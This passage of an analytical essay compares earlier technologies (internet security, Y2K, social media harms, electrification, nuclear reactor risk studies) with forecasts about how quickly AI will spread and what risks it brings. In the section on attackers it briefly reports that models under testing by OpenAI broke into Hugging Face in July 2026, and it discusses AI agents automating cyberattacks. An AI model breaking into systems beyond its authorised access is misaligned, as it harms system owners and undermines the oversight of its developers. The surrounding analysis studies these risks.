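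Under the export rules of the 1990s, American firms typically sold foreigners software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days by trying values on borrowed computers. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which strongly encrypted phone calls and let officials with a court order decrypt them, but almost nobody wanted it. A federal court ruled that source code was a form of speech, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the export restrictions.

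The controls continued to weaken security after they ended. Programmers had built the weak "export-grade" option into common standards, and many never removed it. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make modern browsers and websites use the weak keys of the 1990s. Vermeer notes that weakening encryption for export also contributed to flaws found in 2023 in a radio standard that emergency services use.

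However, the police were right that criminals would use strong encryption, and the ransomware gangs described below depend on it. Investigators found other ways to read criminals' messages. In 2020 European police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and the hack led to more than 6,500 arrests. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American phone networks, US officials advised the public to use encrypted messaging.

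### The digital Pearl Harbor

In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, used almost the same phrase and described attackers derailing trains full of lethal chemicals, contaminating city water supplies and shutting down the power grid across much of the country.

Schwartau already had a small precedent. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing weak passwords. He had programmed it to reinfect some machines that already had a copy, in case their owners were faking an infection to keep it out. He set the rate too high, and copies piled up until the machines became unusable. Administrators removed the worm within days. The usual estimate is that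 it infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, says somebody got this number by guessing that 60,000 computers were online and that the worm had infected ten per cent of them.

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 was much worse. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread from there to companies around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had no way to restore the files. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost almost every copy of the directory that controlled who could log in to its network. Luckily, one copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline before the attack. Maersk used it to rebuild its network, reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days.

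Most attackers want money. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals demand payment for the key. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that victims paid $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $810 million in 2024. In 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, exposed the data of about 190 million people and left pharmacies and hospitals unable to bill normally for weeks. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 American Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021 by disrupting hospitals.

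The attack on Pearl Harbor killed about 2,400 people, and no cyberattack has killed nearly as many. Parts of Panetta's scenario have happened on a smaller scale. Hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The absence of a larger attack does not show that one is impossible. The states with the most skilled hackers have reasons to hold back, including the fear of retaliation, and criminals who collect ransoms from a country's companies have little to gain from wrecking that country. If these motives explain why no larger attack has happened, a change in motives could lead to one without any change in the technology.

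### The millennium bug

The sceptics' favourite example is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. To save expensive memory, early programmers had written years with two digits, so a computer might read 00 as 1900. A program that subtracted a birth year of 60 from 00 would calculate a forty-year-old's age as minus sixty. Many payroll and accounting systems did have this fault. People then began to worry about the chips inside lifts, vehicles and factory equipment, and some predicted that one failure would set off another until the economy stopped functioning. A Project Syndicate column asked whether investors should move into cash and stock up on food.

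Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) reports estimates of A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. He suspects the Australian figure is too high, since the federal government, which was more thorough than most, spent only A$544 million.

Very little went wrong. In Australia and New Zealand, the most serious failure reported in the first hours was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions an American spy satellite that was out of action for a few days. Officials credited the repairs, but Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, thinks most of the money spent on them was wasted.

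His best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. The country repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of Y2K repairs would have judged that work inadequate. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Neither country had serious trouble, nor did the many small businesses in the English-speaking world that had done nothing. He concludes that most organisations should have "fixed on failure", waiting to see what broke and then repairing it.

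To explain this, the US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion suggested in its final report of March 2000 that the unprepared countries were less computerised. Quiggin calls that absurd for Italy, and adds that old systems should have been the most vulnerable. The Council also suggested that these countries had borrowed American fixes and information. Quiggin replies that this does not fit the official story, in which enormous numbers of devices had to be checked individually, and that if borrowing worked, Australia should have done it too.

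These are good replies, but they don't show that the repairs were useless. Italy did work on its critical systems, and its banks and offices bought much of the same software as everyone else, so they received repairs that American companies had paid for. Nobody observed a rich country that made no repairs. The comparison is strong evidence that the last few hundred billion dollars of checking was unnecessary, but much weaker evidence that the first few billion was.

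Quiggin also argues that the expected warning signs had not appeared by the middle of 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur that year, which implies nearly twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. That estimate is a little too confident, because if critical failures happened independently and three were expected in 1999, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. An expected three in 1999 would imply five or six in 2000, which is enough to justify careful work on hospitals and power stations, but not on every minor device.

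Fixing computers only after they fail also requires somebody to notice the failure. In Sheffield, a date error made a hospital computer miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and nobody caught it until May 2000. By then, 154 women had received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Managers had reason to spend on Y2K whether or not the spending was needed. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit if nothing happened and all the blame if something did, especially in countries where customers could sue. A manager who overspent could say the quiet outcome proved that the spending had worked. No government did a serious study afterwards of whether the spending was justified. Australia's official review was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits. Rankin (2000), in *Y2K*, was arguing within a week of the event that the benefits had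 exceeded the costs. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

### Myanmar and the teenagers

The debates of the 1990s gave little attention to some of the internet's most serious harms. From 2014, cheap phones brought millions of people in Myanmar online within a few years, and for many of them Facebook was effectively the internet. Soldiers and nationalist monks used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In 2017 the army killed thousands of Rohingya and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. The chairman of a UN fact-finding mission said social media had played a "determining role". Reuters found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. In 2018 the company accepted that it had not done enough.

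It is hard to say how many people would have died without Facebook. The army had expelled large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, before Facebook existed, and could have burned villages without it. But Facebook gave propagandists a very large audience at a time when the company could barely read their posts.

The effect of social media on teenagers' mental health is more disputed. In American government surveys, the share of high-school girls who reported feeling persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36 per cent in 2011 to 57 per cent in 2021. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge blame smartphones and social media, which spread in the same years. Some evidence supports a causal effect. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, and the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that students' mental health got worse at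 colleges that had just gained access.

Other researchers think the effect is tiny or absent. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that the link may arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online, and that girls' distress has other plausible causes. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

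Haidt and Twenge reply that averaging over all screens and both sexes hides the problem. They say the correlation for girls and social media is nearer 0.15 or 0.2, which would still explain only 2 to 4 per cent of the variation. Their better argument is that comparing individuals misses effects on a whole group. If a girl's friends have all moved online, she may be lonely even without a phone, and a survey would then find little difference between her and a heavy user. The college study captures some of this group effect, because whole campuses gained access at once, but its subjects were young adults using an early version of Facebook. In December 2025, while the dispute continued, Australia barred children under 16 from having accounts on the main platforms.

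### People who expected too little

Other people made the opposite mistake by expecting too little of the internet. In February 1995 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down a hacker, wrote in Newsweek that online shopping and online newspapers would not amount to much, noting that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. Enthusiasts had argued that a network's value grows with the square of its users, because the number of possible connections grows at roughly that rate. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman objected that "most people have nothing to say to each other!" and predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine.

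Both men knew a lot about their subject. Stoll was right that the internet of 1995 was slow, confusing and full of rubbish, but he assumed these faults were permanent when engineers and businesses were already working on them. Krugman was right that most possible connections are worthless. He underestimated how much people would value the rest, and how many uses had nothing to do with conversation. Experts could also be too alarmed. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for linking computers, predicted in 1995 that the internet would collapse in 1996. He later conceded the error by blending his column and eating it in front of an audience.

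### How absorption worked

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan credit ordinary improvements with making the internet safer. Most of these made flaws easier to find or less damaging if left unfixed. Governments did not make the internet safer by keeping people off it.

The most basic defense is patching, in which a company that learns of a flaw corrects the code and sends the correction to its customers. In the early 2000s, worms repeatedly spread through Windows computers. Microsoft began releasing fixes monthly in 2003, and a year later it released an update that turned on a firewall by default to block unwanted connections. Patches only help people who install them. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. It also stole passwords, so one unpatched computer could endanger others that were up to date.

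Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who report flaws. The browser company Netscape started a bounty program in 1995, and large software firms now spend millions of dollars a year on them. They give a skilled hacker a legal way to profit from a discovery that criminals might also buy. Browsers now also run each website's code in a sandbox, a confined area with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker who finds one flaw usually needs another to get out.

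Defenders also used the attackers' tools. A fuzzer, which anyone can download, feeds a program malformed input until it crashes, and the crash often reveals a flaw that somebody could exploit. Kapoor and Narayanan describe fuzzers and similar tools as having been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years. They argue that these tools helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have better access to their own systems and more money for testing. Google has run a free fuzzing service since 2016, and by 2025 it had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software.

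In 1986, Congress made it a crime to break into many kinds of computers, and a jury convicted Morris under that law in 1990. Criminal law works less well against ransomware gangs in Russia, whose government rarely arrests them if they leave Russian targets alone.

Insurance spreads the cost of an attack, and insurers often refuse to cover companies that lack backups or secure logins. They cover ordinary cybercrime, but many are reluctant to cover a "digital Pearl Harbor." When the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, its insurers argued that their policies excluded acts of war. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck. Lloyd's of London then told its members that, from 2023, their policies must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

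These methods worked because most failures were local, recoverable and visible. Other organisations kept running and could help, a company with a clean copy of its data could start again, and people noticed when a computer stopped working. There were exceptions. NotPetya spread widely, and spies have stayed inside networks for months without anyone noticing. Facebook did not see the harms in Myanmar in time, and they could not be reversed or prevented with a software patch.

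The process was also painful. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had a complete advantage for a short period, and that 15-year-olds could take major shopping sites offline. They think government action on cybersecurity might have reduced the damage.

### Which claims about AI survive

The internet's history supports the view that current fears about AI will be wrong in many details. The people who worried about the internet in the 1990s relied on weak studies, expected sudden disasters and missed some of the harms that mattered most. The encryption controls also show that a badly designed precaution can fail to stop determined users and leave everyone else less safe.

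The case for optimism is strongest for ordinary cybercrime. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that language models extend decades of automated flaw-finding, which society has absorbed without extraordinary restrictions. That is a reasonable starting point, but a fuzzer usually produces a crash, which a skilled person then has to turn into a working attack. An AI agent that could do both would remove a shortage of skill that has protected many weak targets. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they note that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt a new tool. Defenders do have to wait, and even if AI finds a flaw in a hospital's software for them in seconds, the flaw is dangerous until the hospital installs the patch.

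The bomb recipes are somewhat reassuring about misuse beyond computers, because they show that instructions alone do not create many attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise argue that biological weapons require materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. But society can tolerate seven terrorist bomb cases a year partly because a homemade bomb destroys a building at most. If a homemade disease could spread around the world, even one success in several decades might be too many, and society could not learn from failures in the way that software companies did.

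The Morris worm was a small loss of control, because it did something its maker had not intended and could not stop. But it could not change its methods when administrators began removing it, so their success is weak evidence that people could contain a system that could adapt.

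## How quickly general-purpose technologies change a society

The internet took decades to spread, and engineers, insurers and police used that time to deal with many of its harms. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's large economic and social effects will also take decades to arrive. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

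### The argument from slow diffusion

The argument has three premises: a technology has large effects only when people and organisations put it to use and rearrange their work around it, this diffusion is slow, and slow diffusion gives institutions time to notice problems and respond. If all three are true of AI, society will probably absorb it as it absorbed electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor stop a little short of that conclusion. They call their view a prescription as well as a prediction. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they say that chatbots have already had social effects that almost nobody foresaw, and that institutions will have to react nimbly to more of them. But they say people don't need to worry so much about how fast AI's abilities grow, because its benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when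 companies develop it.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to society into invention, innovation and diffusion. In slides with the same title, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and lists what slows each stage.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
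| Innovation, or turning methods into products | A code editor with AI built in | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Products tailored closely to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The gap between a model and a useful product is easy to underrate. A language model can pass the bar exam, but as Narayanan points out, a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions.

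Products also improve through use, so slow adoption slows innovation. A self-driving car has to drive on real roads to collect the data that makes it better, and its makers cannot safely put many more cars on the road until the existing ones drive well. This process took more than two decades. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours because its mistakes could not hurt anyone.

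Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models are harder to test. The health software company Epic built one to detect sepsis, and it did well in the company's own trials but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

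They think these limits would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because most of them lie outside the software. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Better technology has long existed, and the obstacle is getting institutions to agree on the change.

### Forty years from power station to factory

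The electrification of factories is a historical model for how general-purpose technologies spread. Thomas Edison's first central power station opened in lower Manhattan in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. The share was just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929 (David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*).

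Factories were slow to switch to electricity because they already had a working source of power. A steam engine or water wheel turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the same shafting. This left most of electricity's potential unused, but scrapping a serviceable factory rarely paid. Electricity from outside suppliers was also expensive until large regional utilities brought the price down, mostly after 1914.

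The large gains from electricity came in the 1920s, when firms built new factories and gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and one department could stop for changes without shutting down the others.

Economists measure this kind of gain with total factor productivity, output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Devine (1983) found a similar acceleration in output per hour of work, from 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 to 3.1 per cent after. That increase cuts the time it takes output per hour to double from 54 years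 to 23.

Rising wages gave firms another reason to reorganise around electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than they had been ten years earlier. The forty-year delay therefore depended partly on events unrelated to electricity, and it could easily have been shorter or longer.

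The switch to electricity took less time in Japan. David and Wright report that Japan borrowed all of its electrical technology, yet by 1930 its factories had gone further in the switch than American ones. Many small Japanese workshops had never owned a steam engine and went straight from hand looms to looms with electric motors. AI may be closer to the Japanese case than the American one, because most offices already have the computers and connections it needs. Procedures, contracts and laws written for work that people do would still need replacing, though these are less visible than equipment.

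### Steam, computers and the productivity paradox

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, explained this paradox using the history of electrification. He argued that firms in the 1980s were like factory owners who had attached electric motors to their old shafts, and that productivity would rise once they reorganised.

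The gains came in the mid-1990s, when American labour productivity growth roughly doubled to nearly 3 per cent a year. Many economists attribute much of the increase to computers, but the boom lasted only about ten years. Krugman, who once expected the internet to matter no more than the fax machine, now thinks the boom's "disappointingly early petering out" deserves as much attention as the story of electrification.

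Steam was the slowest of the three. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimated that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's invention. According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, the early low-pressure engines burned so much coal that they were worth using in only a few industries, such as coal mining and cotton. After 1850, high-pressure engines made steam worth using in more industries.

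In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) applies the history of earlier technologies to AI and finds that steam, electricity and information technology all had big effects after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, takes the faster gains from computers as evidence that societies have become better at exploiting new technologies, and expects AI to raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity did.

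The lags seem to be shrinking, but the pattern depends on the starting dates chosen. Watt patented his engine in 1769, about 60 years before steam had much effect on growth. Electricity took about 40 years from Edison's power station. Computers took about 25 years if we count from the first microprocessor, which went on sale in 1971, but 44 if we count from the first commercial computers of 1951, and in that case they were no faster than electricity. AI's starting date is also debatable, because researchers have worked on it since the 1950s but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Three cases with such uncertain starting dates are not enough to predict whether AI's main effects will come in ten years or in thirty.

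AI's effects also depend on what kind of invention it is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity only until everybody had one. The dynamo, which generates electricity, kept prompting new inventions, while the microscope improved research itself. Crafts thought AI might also make research more productive, which he saw as the essence of the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, some of AI's largest effects could begin in a few laboratories, well before the average firm has reorganised.

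### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The project's forecasters also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at nearly everything within a few years. They expect AI's part in its own development to set off a loop of rapid improvement within two to ten years. This is their main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, but they also deny that advanced AI would be slow to spread.

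The forecasters argue that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital that buys a sepsis detector needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot only has to type a question. The forecasters cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. People can start using a chatbot without their employer's help, and sometimes against its rules, because they can talk to it roughly as they would to an assistant.

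Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that such figures combine very different uses. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. One survey found 76 per cent and another 12 per cent for what sounds like nearly the same thing, so neither figure is reliable evidence of how deeply AI has entered medicine.

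The forecasters also object to the lesson from self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, while software needed two decades. They see this as a sign that current AI learns inefficiently from data, and they see no reason why future AI should. This is a good objection to the idea that learning must be slow, but it is less convincing about the time needed for testing. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death. Even a fleet that never killed anybody would have to drive about 240 million miles before its makers could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. Faster learning does not reduce that number, although a company with many cars can reach it sooner.

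Their best point is that adoption across most of the economy may not matter. In their scenario, the important users are the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. AI companies know how to use their own models and face few rules about doing so. In one survey, 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Neither figure shows that officials or soldiers rely on AI for anything important. But AI could help start a war before most businesses had adopted it, and a forecast based on the average firm would miss that.

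### Many users and small effects

People who disagree about how quickly AI is spreading can both be right, because those who say it is spreading quickly usually cite the number of users, while those who say it is spreading slowly cite its effect on output.

In an August 2024 survey, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent in three years. But a computer cost far more than a free chatbot, and most of the new users did not use AI much. People used it for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours, and the researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. Each estimate is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the researchers in effect assumed that an hour of work with AI yields 25 per cent more than an hour without it.

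A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Facebook or Netflix did. Narayanan and Kapoor call it misleading because a chatbot is useful from the first day, while a social network is of little use until your friends join. They also say the chart leaves out the slowdown that followed, since ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. The slowdown did not last, and in October 2025 Altman said that 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, were using ChatGPT every week.

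The claim that access is not the same as use is better supported. An upgrade can reach hundreds of millions of people overnight and change very little about what they do. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, but almost a year later fewer than 1 per cent of users tried one on any given day.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals have. The share of American firms that reported using AI to the US Census Bureau rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). At that rate, about half a percentage point a month, the share would pass 50 per cent in early 2031. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from 5 to 50 per cent of factory power. The measures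 differ, since a firm counts as a user of AI if one employee drafts letters with it, but AI still seems to be spreading through business faster than electricity did.

The effect on profits is harder to find. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37 per cent. That measure is crude because it misses growth in gains that firms had already reported. Still, if wider use reliably led to profit, more firms should have begun to report some.

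The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan (2026) describes their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Writing code is only part of producing a release, because programmers also have to decide what to build, check the code and fix what breaks. Suppose AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else. If writing code was originally 36 per cent of the work behind a release, releases would rise by 30 per cent, as the economists found. Even if writing code took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56 per cent. Downloads also depend on whether people want the extra software.

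All this fits what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but it would also fit a much faster transition. ChatGPT is almost four years old, and four years after Edison opened his power station, electricity had done almost nothing for American factories. The profit figures for 2026 are good evidence against the most dramatic forecasts of immediate change, but they might look much the same whether AI's main effects were going to arrive after ten years or forty.

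### Attackers, tests and weavers

Even if AI takes decades to transform the economy, some of its dangers could arrive much sooner. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which responds to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They reply that their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society can withstand the attacks. They say they never based it on slow diffusion, since attackers do not have to wait for a technology to spread.

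This is a large concession, because it means the argument from slow diffusion does not apply to misuse. Some of the factors in Narayanan's table that slow diffusion even favour attackers. A hospital cannot use a tool that fails four times out of five, but a hacker may be able to. If attempts take little effort and each has an independent one in five chance of success, ten attempts give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. Keeping the best models out of criminals' hands does not help much either, since Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind.

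Loss of control may also happen before a technology diffuses. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running a model with access to tools is already a kind of deployment. If so, deployment begins inside the laboratory, long before the years of gradual adoption that are supposed to give everyone time to adapt.

Slow diffusion does matter for jobs and wages, where it could give governments years to retrain people or change the tax system, though history gives some reason to doubt that they would. Kishtainy describes the English hand-loom weavers, who prospered when machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century and were ruined when weaving was mechanized too. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British real wages stagnated for decades while output per worker rose, and caught up only after the middle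 of the nineteenth century. Crafts disagreed that the period is a model of a technology doing major harm to workers' living standards, but the weavers were ruined even though steam, by his own account, spread slowly.

Kishtainy points out that governments today have tools for influencing the economy that governments in the early nineteenth century lacked, so they could do more with the time available. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US government will do so. Preparing schools, hospitals and power grids for AI would require it to pass laws, spend money and get many agencies to cooperate, and they say decades of added procedures and vetoes have made it bad at all three. They consider its efforts so far underwhelming.

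### A four-year response

The faster a technology grows, the less time institutions have to respond to it. They may need four years or more to notice a problem, agree on a law and enforce it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Lawmakers have since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

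A quantity that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years. One that doubles every four months doubles twelve times in those four years and grows 4,096-fold. Institutions would have to respond within 16 months to keep the faster one's growth to 16-fold.

The four-month figure comes from measurements of AI. The research group METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) describes the best-known version, which tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time. A stricter version requires success 80 per cent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time for the stricter version at 4.2 months. Over four years this gives growth of about 2,750-fold instead of 4,096-fold,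 so adding six days to the doubling time cuts the total by a third. Neither number should be treated as a forecast, but both are far above 16.

If AI models can handle one-hour tasks today, then in four years they would handle tasks of 16 hours, or two working days, if that length doubled every year, and tasks of 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work, if it doubled every four months.

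Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete does not double the harm it can do. The tasks used to test models are self-contained and easy to score, while a real attack also takes a motive, a target and often physical materials. Defenders can also use the same models. And the harm from a particular attack may not grow smoothly. Suppose a cyberattack takes an expert 200 hours to prepare, and a model fails at any task longer than one hour. After seven doublings, the model can handle 128-hour tasks but still adds nothing to the danger from this attack. After the eighth, it can handle 256-hour tasks, and anyone with the model can attempt the attack.

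Real models fail more gradually than this, but the example shows why the starting date matters. With a doubling every year, the attack becomes possible after eight years, so institutions that need four years to respond can wait four years before they begin. With a doubling every four months, it becomes possible after 32 months, so institutions that begin today will be 16 months late. If they begin only after the first attack, as legislators did with bomb-making instructions and many other dangers, they will be four years late at either speed.

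## Nuclear power: accidents, public fear and the price of caution

In March 1957, nine months before the first full-scale nuclear power station in the United States started up, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published WASH-740, a study of what a reactor accident could do in the worst case. We can now judge that forecast and its successors against almost seventy years of experience.

### Two official forecasts

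WASH-740, a study by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, considered an accident at a reactor about 30 miles from a large city. In its worst case, half of the radioactive material that had built up in the fuel escaped, and the wind carried it towards the city. The study estimated that this could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage to property. It did not calculate how likely this was, but experts' guesses ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion a year for each large reactor. Private insurers would not cover a loss on that scale, so Congress capped the industry's liability at $560 million later in 1957.

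Opponents of nuclear power quoted the worst case for years. Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the AEC, called the study an "albatross around our necks", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1964 a congressional committee asked for an update. The new figures were worse because reactors had become larger, with a worst case of about 45,000 deaths.

The AEC hoped that a low probability would put these figures in context. A contractor with very little operating data concluded that a major accident would happen at most once in every 500 years of reactor operation, which could mean two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion, which the AEC's staff dismissed as useless. The commission did not publish the update.

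The AEC tried again in the 1970s with a new study. Officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. The operating record was too short to show this. Commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without melting any fuel, according to the new study's summary, which the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility reproduces. By the method used earlier for ten harmless technologies, that record rules out only a rate above one fuel melt per 67 reactor-years.

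Norman Rasmussen of MIT and his team therefore used fault trees, which engineers had developed for aircraft and spacecraft. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a melted core requires a pump and its backup to fail on the same day, and each has a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of both is one in 10,000. Engineers can measure how often pumps fail without seeing a core melt. Their report, WASH-1400, appeared in 1975 and estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way.

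Multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are independent. If a flood would disable both pumps, the chance of losing both is at least the chance of that flood, which may be higher than one in 10,000. The engineers also have to think of every important sequence of failures, which the NRC calls a tall order for an accident that had never happened. In 1978 a review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had "greatly understated" its margin of error, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary.

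The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came two months later and restored the study's reputation. WASH-1400 had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes when most engineers were worried about a large pipe suddenly breaking. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread their instruments.

### Five damaged cores

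Power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, according to the IAEA's database. If WASH-1400's estimate had applied to all these reactors, about one core would have melted. Accidents have destroyed or badly damaged five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

It is debatable whether Chernobyl belongs in the count. Its reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that could surge in power as its cooling water boiled away, and no Western country built one for electricity. Excluding Chernobyl also means excluding about 600 reactor-years of RBMK operation. Counting Fukushima three times is also debatable, since one tsunami wrecked all three reactors.

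| | Counting damaged cores | Counting accidents |
|---|---|---|
| All power reactors (20,000 reactor-years) | 5, or one in 4,000 | 3, or one in 6,700 |
| Without Chernobyl's design (19,400 reactor-years) | 4, or one in 4,900 | 2, or one in 9,700 |

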